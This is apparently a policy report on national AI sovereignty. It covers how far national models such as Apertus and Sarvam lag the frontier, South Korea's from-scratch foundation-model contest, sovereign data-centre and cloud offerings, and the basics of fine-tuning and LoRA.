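Distillation helps the follower. Epoch guesses that it makes computing several times more effective across a broad range of tasks, and more than that on narrow ones. If it cuts the follower's costs by a factor of four, the lag in the formula shrinks by about seven months.

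The size of the follower's model limits what distillation can do. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent, but a version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so a national programme that relies on distillation to stay close to the frontier still depends on foreign developers.

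### How the national models did

Apertus is the best test of the formula because its computing bill is known. Using the middle of the $9 million to $18 million range, the formula gives a lag of about 1.9 years. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model in its own products, estimates that the first version was around two years behind the best American models when it launched in September 2025 (Ibrahim, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). The match is encouraging, but Magnolfi's figure is one engineer's estimate, and the formula's inputs are uncertain enough that a lag of one year or three would also have been consistent with it.

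A practical comparison also suggests a long lag. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried Apertus in a system that answers residents' questions about the city. In Liip's *Apertus after 8 months*, 55 percent of Apertus's answers were good, compared with 72 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model even then, fourteen months before Apertus came out. But Liip's controlled test had only 20 questions, and some of the system's errors come from the software that finds relevant documents.

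The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, after training the same 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens. Liip found that it followed instructions better and narrowed the gap with commercial models. By then, however, Liip had replaced GPT-4o-mini in its public service with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in a newer OpenAI family (Liip, *Apertus 1.5*). Version 2.0 of Apertus is due in 2027, according to the Swiss roadmap.

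Some of Apertus's lag comes from its developers' deliberate choices. About 40 percent of the training text is in languages other than English, and the collection covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh. This breadth does little to raise scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, says that full openness also rules out some data and lowers performance. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models", and the team's choice of data suggests that he means it.

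India's Sarvam AI has better independent scores. It trained two models from scratch in India on computing from the government's IndiaAI Mission, and released them in early 2026. The larger, with 106 billion parameters, scored 18 on an index of general ability in Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Open-weight models of about the same size did better:

| Model | Score, April 2026 |
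| --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | 12 |

Sarvam's models trailed gpt-oss-120B, a free model that OpenAI had released about half a year earlier. Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 on a group of tasks that involve acting over several steps. But on a hard test of programming in a command-line terminal, it scored 1.5 percent, against 20.5 percent for GLM-4.5-Air. It also tended to guess when it lacked the answer.

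Still, Sarvam improved quickly. Its previous model, built on weights from the French company Mistral, scored only 8. The new model is more than four times larger, so the comparison doesn't prove that training from scratch gives better results, but Sarvam's score didn't fall when it stopped using Mistral's weights.

Neither Sarvam 105B nor Apertus has a score on the current version of Artificial Analysis's index, which has harder tests, many of them long office or programming tasks.

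Putting a headline budget into the formula can be misleading. The Indian government awarded BharatGen, a university consortium, about 989 crore rupees (roughly $110 million) in 2025. BharatGen uses its funding to build speech and document-reading models as well as Param2, which has just 17 billion parameters. If the whole award went into training one model, the formula would put that model only about a year behind the frontier.

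About two-thirds of the from-scratch national models that CNAS tracks are small, with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS judges that all of them lag far behind the frontier. Spain's ALIA, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on a public supercomputer, has 40 billion parameters.

Japan's plan is much larger. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported that the government would put about ¥1 trillion, a little over $6 billion, into domestic AI models over five years. That is about $1.3 billion a year, whereas Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in late 2026. With those annual figures as B and C, the formula gives a lag of about a year and a half. So even Japan's budget would probably not be enough to reach the frontier, and the lag would grow if the yearly amount stayed fixed.

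Followers with more experience have done better than the formula predicts. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and which GPT-6 Astra led in September with 166 points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. At the frontier's current pace, a two-year lag is about 28 points, more than three times the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model, which a government could download for free.

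## What has South Korea's contest for a home-built model shown?

South Korea has tried to get close to the frontier by making its AI companies compete for government support. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which aimed to produce Korean models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones. After two rounds, no team is near that target, and the ministry has eliminated the team that came closest.

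### Five teams and a target

In August 2025 the ministry chose five of 15 applicants: Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It promised them a combined 200 billion won (about $150 million) in chips, data and other help, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The ministry planned to drop one team roughly every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, and to support those two through 2027.

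For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and shared them among the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news and broadcasts from Korean companies. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the budget for the whole project at about $350 million.

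Benchmarks count for 40 points out of 100, a panel of outside experts for 35, and people who try the models for 25. Whether a team meets the 95 percent target depends on which foreign model it compares itself with. In the first round, some of the benchmark points depended on a comparison with a model each team had picked. As a result, vice minister Ryu Je-myung could announce in January 2026 that some teams, including LG, had exceeded 100 percent of their targets, while admitting that they still trailed the frontier.

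LG won that round easily, with 31.6 of the 35 expert points and all 25 user points. NC AI came last. Naver finished in the top four, which should have been enough to advance, but the ministry disqualified it.

### What counts as "from scratch"?

Naver lost its place over a vision encoder, a separate neural network that lets a language model handle pictures. The encoder cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the main model can process alongside the numbers that stand for words. Naver had taken its encoder from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Outsiders discovered this by comparing the weights of the two encoders, which were very similar.

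Naver replied that it already had its own vision technology and had chosen Alibaba's encoder because it was a stable, standard part. Naver argued that if the main model is the brain, the encoder is only the optic nerve, and that it could replace the encoder later. Critics answered that an encoder also picks out what matters in a picture, which is partly the brain's job. Industry sources estimated that the encoder made up about 12 percent of the model's parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

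The ministry had asked for models that were Korean from design through pre-training, not fine-tuned foreign models. It had not said whether this applied to added parts such as encoders. In early January, after the teams had presented their models, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that there were no specific criteria for "from scratch".

When the ministry announced the results on 15 January, it set a minimum rule that teams may use open-source designs but must start the weights from fresh values and do the training themselves. Teams must also be able to develop and run their models in any situation without outside control, follow licences and credit their sources, Digital Today reported.

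Ryu said Naver had used the foreign weights "as-is", in a frozen state, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). But *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (Naver Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026) says the vision encoder stayed "unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn Korean landmarks and script. Ryu also mentioned an audio encoder and may have meant that one. Naver would have broken the rule either way, since further training of Alibaba's weights is still fine-tuning.

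Korean academics disagreed about the rule. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University found the decision predictable, because the government wants to use these models in critical infrastructure. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argued that a team need not build everything itself if it has the right to modify and run the model independently (Digital Today).

Lee Kyung-jeon has the better argument if the worry is that a foreign supplier could cut off access, since Alibaba cannot switch off an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. The rule makes more sense as a test of skill. Ryu objected to teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience", and a team that has never trained an encoder may be unable to make the next one. But Naver said it could make one. The ministry could have tested that by giving Naver until the second round to replace the encoder, but instead the project lost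 a company that had been training language models since before ChatGPT.

The rule also does not cover much of what a model learns from. Naver's team fine-tuned a small Qwen model to grade Korean documents and used it to decide which were good enough for training. An Alibaba model therefore helped choose the Korean text that Naver's model learned from, and would have done so even if Naver had built its own encoder.

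### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage faced a more serious charge from Ko Suk-hyun, who runs a rival start-up called Sionic AI. Ko claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B might be a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that keep signals at a steady size as they pass between layers. Their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 96.8 percent.

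That number is weak evidence of copying. LayerNorm parameters usually start at one and stay positive, so the lists from two unrelated models will point in much the same direction. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, compared the method to accusing one English dictionary of copying another because both contain the same alphabet.

Kim also had better evidence. At a public session on 2 January, he showed training logs and copies of the model saved over three months, KoreaTechDesk reported. The model's prediction errors started high and fell gradually, as one would expect if the weights had started from random values. A copy of a finished model would have made good predictions from the beginning. Ko's side apologised, and the ministry later confirmed that Upstage had met the training requirement. Experts did criticise how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited their sources.

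The two disputes suggest that a ministry can enforce a from-scratch rule by requiring every team to keep a complete training record. If a model's weights resemble another model's, that record can settle whether the team trained it from scratch.

### Motif comes first and goes out

Because two teams were out instead of one, the ministry held an extra competition for a fourth place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined to try again. Kakao's earlier bid had failed, and some in the industry thought this was because its partnership with OpenAI conflicted with the idea of sovereign AI (Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review*). The ministry gave the place to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people whose bid it had also rejected in 2025.

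All four teams released new models in July 2026. The second round used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as its global benchmark:

| Team and model | Parameters | Index score | Share of the leading score (63) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motif: Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 | 75% |
| Upstage: Solar Open2 | 250 billion | 37 | 59% |
| SK Telecom: A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | 56% |
| LG: K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | 49% |

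A version of Anthropic's Claude Opus had the leading score. The government estimated that a Korean model needed a score above 57 to meet the 95 percent target, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three.

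It gave no individual scores at first. After complaints about secrecy in a publicly funded contest, it published the best score in each category but still withheld the totals (Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026)). Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, obtained Motif's own results:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | Best team |
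| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean government benchmark | 15 | 12.7 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Expert review | 35 | 27.1 | 29.5 (LG) |
| Professional users | 15 | 8.4 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| Citizens | 10 | 5.7 | 7.6 (LG) |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | Not published |

The ministry's published averages imply that the other three teams averaged about 70. Motif scored nearly 3 points higher than they did on the benchmarks, but more than 2 points lower with the experts and nearly 5 lower with the users.

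The ministry converted the index scores in a way that hurt Motif. It divided them by four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to 4 points. Even the best model in the world would have earned less than 16 of the 25 points. If the ministry had given the best Korean model full marks and scaled the others proportionally, Motif would have finished about half a point below the average of the other three, which might have been enough to stay in the contest.

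Kan and colleagues call the result baffling. Users knew which company had made each model, so a famous name may have helped. The experts could give up to 15 of their 35 points for impact on the wider AI industry at home and abroad (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif’s Rejection*). A start-up will struggle to match a phone company on that criterion.

The ministry had a reasonable case too. A model can do well on benchmarks and still be unpleasant to use, and the 49 professionals and 185 citizens who tried the models gave Motif low marks. Some people suspected Motif of training for the test, but Artificial Analysis found no evidence of this and the ministry didn't hold the suspicion against the company. Ryu argued that the larger aim was to strengthen the Korean AI industry, as Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major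 Overhaul Next Year?* (2026) reports. The surviving companies had more to offer towards that aim, since Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum and worked with the Korean chipmaker FuriosaAI, and SK Telecom was applying its model in defence.

But one company can build the best model and another can distribute it. The teams publish their weights, so SK Telecom could offer Motif 3 to its own customers. The ministry scored each team as a self-contained package, so it ended its support for the strongest developer over weak distribution, which another team could have provided. Korea still has Motif 3 but may lose its successor, since Kan and colleagues think Motif might have to move abroad to find money and chips.

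### What $15 million bought

Motif's result is the most encouraging evidence so far that a small country could afford a good model. Motif's technical report gives enough detail to check the $15 million estimate from Kan and colleagues.

*Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 384 experts and uses eight per token, so only 13.2 billion of the model's 314 billion parameters are active for each token, which saves a lot of computing. Motif pre-trained the model on about 12.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 10^24 calculations.

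Motif had 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, the same number that the government was lending each team. At a third of the chips' top speed, pre-training would have taken about three weeks. Motif joined the contest in February and released the model in July. If it rented the chips for those five months, the analysts' estimate of $15 million works out at a little over $5 an hour per chip. The ministry is budgeting about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team to rent 1,000 B200s for the next six months, or nearly $7 an hour per chip. At that price Motif's computing would have cost about $19 million. The analysts' estimate therefore looks about right, and final pre-training probably accounted for around an eighth of it.

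Much of the rest would have gone on experiments and the later stages of training. Motif trained seven specialist versions of the model, most by reinforcement learning, and then distilled their abilities into a single model. This kind of distillation doesn't depend on a foreign lab, because the specialists and the final model are all Motif's own.

The $15 million excludes salaries and the cost of making the training data. About 70 percent of Motif 3's pre-training data came from collections that Nvidia released for free. Motif designed its own model and tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and the ministry praised its technical independence. But without free collections like Nvidia's, a team would have had to gather and clean trillions of tokens itself.

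Nvidia has good reason to share its data, since every new developer is a potential customer for its chips. It cannot take back data that Motif already has, but if it stopped releasing new collections, the next Korean model would cost more to train. The from-scratch rule has therefore left Korean developers dependent on Nvidia for data as well as chips.

### A second programme, and an easier goal

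By August the ministry doubted its own contest could work. Ryu reported broad agreement that the ministry should stop spreading chips across several teams and concentrate on competing with frontier models. Two weeks later Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the president's AI council, said the government should review whether the project could still narrow the gap. Ha also warned that American export controls like June's could return at any time, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

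Reports then spread that the ministry might cancel the last evaluation. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon denied the reports, and in early October the ministry announced that it would run two programmes. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. A separate frontier programme will start in March with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), roughly ten times the contest's whole budget.

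The government will invest the new money in exchange for shares and wants private investors to match it. It plans to invite bids as soon as parliament passes the 2027 budget and to choose recipients around February (이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). When it announced the plan, it had not decided whether one company would lead or several would form a joint company, or whether to allow foreign investors. Foreign investors could bring in badly needed money but might also want a say in who may use the model.

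Bae argues for keeping both programmes because they serve different needs. Factories and public offices often want a model that is cheap, fast, secure and good at one job. A frontier model is for harder problems, including defence against the kind of cyberattack that Anthropic's Mythos made people worry about. Cancelling the contest would also break a promise to companies that had invested in it. Ryu is considering giving the two finalists some advantage in the new programme, but doesn't want that to distort where the money goes.

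Lee Seong-yeop, who had supported the from-scratch rule, doubts that the division will last, because if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and ministries will probably use its model and ignore the other two. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for the same datasets and suggests upgrading the existing models instead (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). An industry official quoted by Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, wants the government to link the two programmes so that the companies' work isn't wasted.

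The case for two programmes would be stronger if their goals differed more. Bae now wants the contest to bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models that people use around the world. Ryu calls parity with the richest American companies an unrealistic aim, and thinks the frontier programme could come close to the best Chinese open models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Both programmes are therefore trying to get close to roughly the same models, on very different budgets.

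Ministers blame the change of course on how fast the leading models have improved. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy". Han has a point, because a target of 95 percent of the leading models' performance was always going to rise with those models, but the budget did not rise to match.

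The new programme could repeat the mistake. With matching private money it would have about $7 billion, less than Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter, and the Chinese models it hopes to approach will keep improving. Choi wants the government to define its goal and set a deadline. For cybersecurity, it could ask for a Korean model that finds the software flaws Mythos could find in June 2026, a goal that wouldn't change while Korean developers worked towards it.

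## Do national data centres reduce dependence or move it to other suppliers?

A government that has trained its own model, or stored a copy of someone else's, needs chips to run it, and nearly all of those chips come from American companies. CNAS concludes that a country building its own data centres to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

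CNAS is right about the suppliers, but "only" is too strong. Chips that a ministry owns keep working after their maker stops selling to it, whereas a cloud company can end a service within hours.

### Who can stop a data centre?

| Part | Who can withhold it | What happens then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators (AI chips) | Nvidia, AMD or the US government | Installed chips keep working, but the owner can't replace or add any |
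| Networking equipment | Mostly American firms such as Cisco | The same |
| Software for the chips | Usually the chip maker | Installed versions keep working, but fixes and support for new models stop |
| Daily operation | The company that runs the cloud | The service can stop the same day |
| Power | Usually a domestic utility | Everything stops once the backup runs out |
| Legal jurisdiction | Any government with authority over the operator | The operator may have to hand over data or suspend the service |

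The slow risks are still serious. If a country lost its supply of new chips and a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, about two-thirds would still work after four years. But the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, so other countries would by then get five times as much for their money. A ministry using AI to draft benefit letters could manage with the remaining chips, but a national programme trying to follow the frontier could not.

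The US government has more say over chip supply than most buyers realise. Its rules require a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, enforces this only for certain groups of countries, such as those under American arms embargoes, and for companies based in some of them. BIS does not enforce the requirement for most allies, but it could presumably start doing so by changing its guidance.

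BIS also adjusts the limits as policy changes. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) let Chinese buyers apply for chips below set levels of processing power and memory speed, case by case and with conditions. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below those levels.

### What companies sell as sovereignty

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's AWS and OpenAI offer governments as AI sovereignty. The survey, which Stanford HAI published in July, draws on company announcements and press reports. It counts a project only if the seller or its partners presented it in terms of sovereignty. For instance, it counts a cluster of Nvidia chips only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory".

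This method gives a good picture of what companies promise, but it can't show how well their products would work in a cut-off, and the counts depend partly on marketing. Stanford HAI has also received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. The researchers still reach a conclusion that is unflattering to these companies, which is that the products often rearrange a country's dependence on the seller without ending it.

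Nvidia used to sell mainly components, which customers had to combine into a data centre themselves. It now offers "AI factories", complete designs that include the chips, networking, software and energy systems. Some take as little as 90 days to install. Meinhardt and colleagues found AI factory projects in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. The local partner is often a phone company, such as Ooredoo in Qatar.

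The phone company operates the machines and keeps the data in the country. If it also holds the weights of the models it runs, that is a real gain over renting from an American cloud.

A country that has bought Nvidia chips would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to AMD or Intel, which makes it hard to change supplier at the next purchase. The US government can delay deliveries, as Kazakhstan found when it tried to buy its first supercomputer. Nvidia also offers training software, open-weight models and, with Deutsche Telekom, a cloud service. A country that takes the whole package relies less on Google and Microsoft but depends on Nvidia at almost every layer.

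Sovereign AI brings Nvidia roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue. Kan and colleagues explain that Nvidia wants more of this business because OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of new computing capacity, which could leave it with only two major customers, or seven counting the big cloud companies. Nearly all seven are trying to design their own chips. National data centres give Nvidia other buyers, so it has good reason both to keep supplying them and to make it expensive for them to switch suppliers.

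In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare such deals to the concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came for something the country had, while AI companies come to sell. But AI companies may also take something, such as data. In its agreement with OpenAI to help preserve Icelandic, Iceland offered high-quality data in return for access.

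Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a deal transfers. A government buying an AI factory could ask how many local engineers will be able to repair, reprogram and expand it without Nvidia's help.

Microsoft, Google and AWS sell sovereign clouds with several degrees of separation from their ordinary services. In the mildest, the provider still owns and runs everything but adds technical controls. For example, customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep their encryption keys elsewhere so that Microsoft can't read their data. But encryption doesn't prevent the service from being suspended. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably take as an admission that they could receive such an order.

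A local company can also run the hyperscaler's technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, runs one built on Microsoft's. This is meant to put the operator beyond the reach of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. A US order could still stop Google from providing updates to S3NS. The order would not directly shut S3NS down, but without security fixes its cloud would soon become dangerous to use.

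AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is similar in that staff living in the EU run it separately from the rest of AWS, but it offers less legal protection because AWS owns it through German subsidiaries.

The most isolated clouds sit on the customer's premises, with no connection to the hyperscaler's network and sometimes none to the internet. Local staff with security clearance manage them, and governments use them mainly for defence and intelligence. These clouds offer the best protection against a sudden cut-off, though Meinhardt and colleagues mention doubts about how isolated some of them are. They cannot protect an AI assistant from a cut-off if its model runs on a lab's servers elsewhere.

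More separation usually costs more and makes the cloud harder to run, so a government has to decide which work needs it. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, but CNAS lists the American company Oracle as the operator. That may satisfy a government worried about where its data goes, but it is weak protection against an American order to stop the service.

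OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as the foreign branch of Stargate, its American data-centre project. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 partnerships by June 2026. About half involve Stargate data centres, and six deal only with education.

A partner country can get ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, with data kept in the country and, in some cases, a data centre nearby, but it cannot inspect the model, retrain it independently or keep a copy of the weights. Meinhardt and colleagues expect Stargate sites to serve only OpenAI's own models. If Washington repeated its June directive against OpenAI, a partner could have a data centre with working chips but no model to run on them. The owner could load an open-weight model instead if its contract with OpenAI allowed this.

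OpenAI can also leave for its own reasons. It has shelved Stargate UK, an important part of Britain's plans for sovereign AI.

### How many projects have foreign partners?

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in CNAS's index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

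The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, and such projects make up about half of those added since January. Some of them may not have chosen their chips yet, so the rise may not be a sign of growing independence. The index's entry for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish centre for health research, lists only Spanish and EU partners and gives its accelerators as "not specified". Unless Europe produces a competitive chip in time, 1HealthAI will probably buy American ones.

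### Three plans compared

Data-centre plans give their size in power or number of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, which can be used to convert between the two. They estimate that such a cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

| | United Arab Emirates | European Union | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned size | 5 gigawatts | Four or five sites of about 100,000 chips, or 0.5 to 0.9 gigawatts in all | 8.4 gigawatts by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035 |
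| Money | $30 billion for the first gigawatt | Part of a plan to raise €200 billion for AI | $919 billion |
| Chips | Nvidia, on American conditions | Imported | Nvidia's Rubin systems for at least 2.2 gigawatts |
| Owner | A consortium led by G42 | European-led consortia | SK Group, GS Group and Naver |
| Intended users | Emirati agencies and businesses | European AI developers | Korean AI projects and, probably, American labs |
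| Status in late 2026 | Buildings for the first 200 megawatts complete | Planned | Three active sites, with 4.4 gigawatts planned |

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi data centre campus in May 2025. It was to be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the Emirati company in charge, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco.

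In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, as Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports. The preliminary agreement covered hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

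In July 2026 BIS made the chips easier for approved buyers to get. Emirati government agencies no longer need a licence, but state-owned companies still do unless BIS approves them by name. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, have approvals with no end date. The approval for G42 and its cloud company, Core42, expires on 6 April 2027. According to the Federal Register notice, they must become American companies by then or apply again to keep it.

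G42, the UAE's national AI champion, was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). The company may be preparing for the possibility that it will have to become partly or wholly American-owned to keep its easy access to chips. In Washington, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to giving G42 such access because of reports that sensitive technology might reach China.

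Data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops, as a possible target. Six people familiar with the plans for Stargate UAE told Reuters that the UAE was revising them, and four said it would probably spread the later data centres around the country. Officials are also considering air defences and underground halls. G42 says work is going as planned, and the first two buildings were complete by 8 December, as Nagraj reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

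Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the campus's first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. Most of those models belong to American labs. The campus gives the UAE a lot of computing power, but it protects the country from losing access to a model only if someone keeps another model's weights there and has the right to run them.

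The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be publicly supported sites for developing large models, unrelated to Nvidia's similarly named AI factories. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the chips and buildings for four or five sites would cost $12 billion to $25 billion. Together, the sites would have 400,000 to 500,000 processors, fewer than the 550,000 already in Colossus 2, a single American data centre.

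European-led consortia would run the sites, so an American company could not close them the way it can end a cloud contract. The consortia would still import their chips, and they would pay about twice the American price for industrial electricity. That extra cost may encourage developers to train their models elsewhere, though it doesn't make Europe dependent on anyone.

**South Korea.** The Korean plan is much larger, and private companies lead it. SK Group would build 5 of the 8.4 gigawatts due by 2029, GS Group 2.4 and Naver 1. At 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 chips, 8.4 gigawatts is enough for 4.7 million to 6.5 million chips. Kan and colleagues call the timetable aggressive but achievable, because regulation is favourable and the president wants AI infrastructure to be part of his legacy.

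They also expect the owners to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Korea could still benefit. Foreign labs would help pay for power lines, buildings and skilled staff that the country could use later, and a lab that relied on Korean data centres might be slower to abandon Korean customers. But the government would have to secure some capacity for itself, because it can't count on removing a foreign lab during a crisis if the owner has already committed the chips to that lab by contract.

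South Korea also has some leverage over Nvidia. SK Hynix is one of Nvidia's most important memory suppliers, and its chips are due to go into the Nvidia systems that SK Telecom plans to install. Nvidia would have more to lose from a quarrel with Korea than from one with most of its customers. But this leverage would be less useful against a US government willing to let Nvidia suffer.

### Could other chips loosen the hold?

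AMD is the most practical alternative to Nvidia for many countries. France has added 112 AMD processors to its Adastra supercomputer for €25 million. Using two suppliers makes it easier to bargain over prices and gives programmers practice in moving between them. But AMD is American too, so one order from Washington could stop both companies' exports. Google and AWS, which also design AI chips, have the same limitation.

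Domestic chips would offer better protection, but they are behind. Kan and colleagues find that Korea's Rebellions and FuriosaAI still trail Nvidia and AMD in chips in use, software maturity and commercial availability. SiPearl in France, Rapidus in Japan and Mastiska in the UAE are working on other parts of the problem. Chinese chips would leave the buyer exposed to Beijing instead of Washington.

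A domestic chip can be useful to a government even if it can't train a frontier model. A slower chip that runs an existing model reliably could keep essential services going if American supplies stopped. To find out whether it can, ministries would have to run real work on it while they can still switch back to American chips if the software doesn't work.

### How much local computing does a fallback need?

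Meinhardt and colleagues note that local data centres have already helped some developers who previously had to wait behind others for chips. They also make open-weight models useful to governments that can't risk sending their data abroad. Both benefits require far less than 8.4 gigawatts.

Motif trained the best Korean model on 768 chips drawing less than 2 megawatts, about 0.02 percent of the capacity planned for 2029. Serving a whole country's requests would take far more. But if the Korean government reserved 1 percent of the planned capacity, it would have 84 megawatts, enough to run roughly 47,000 to 65,000 chips at Woodward and Rogoyski's ratio. It could rent the chips out in normal times, on condition that it could take them back at short notice and run whichever model it chose. The best time to negotiate that right is while the companies still need the government's help with land,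 power and permits.

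## What does a fine-tuned model keep from the foreign model beneath it?

A government with its own chips still needs a model to run on them, and many national projects start with the weights of a foreign model. Fine-tuning can cheaply adapt those weights to a new language or task, but its effect on the model's opinions, refusals and safety behaviour is harder to predict.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

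In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests and good answers to them. A training program calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of a good answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. After a few thousand examples, the model answers similar requests much as the examples do.

Fine-tuning provides no information about requests outside its examples. If a ministry trains a foreign model on benefit letters, the letters don't show it how to answer questions about Taiwan, so those answers mostly stay as the foreign developer left them. They may still shift somewhat, because the same weights produce every answer.

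Many projects use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the foreign weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

W₀ is one of the model's original grids of weights. B and A are two much thinner grids, r is their width, and α scales the update they add to W₀. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, the developer trains about 65,000 numbers and leaves the 16.8 million original weights unchanged.

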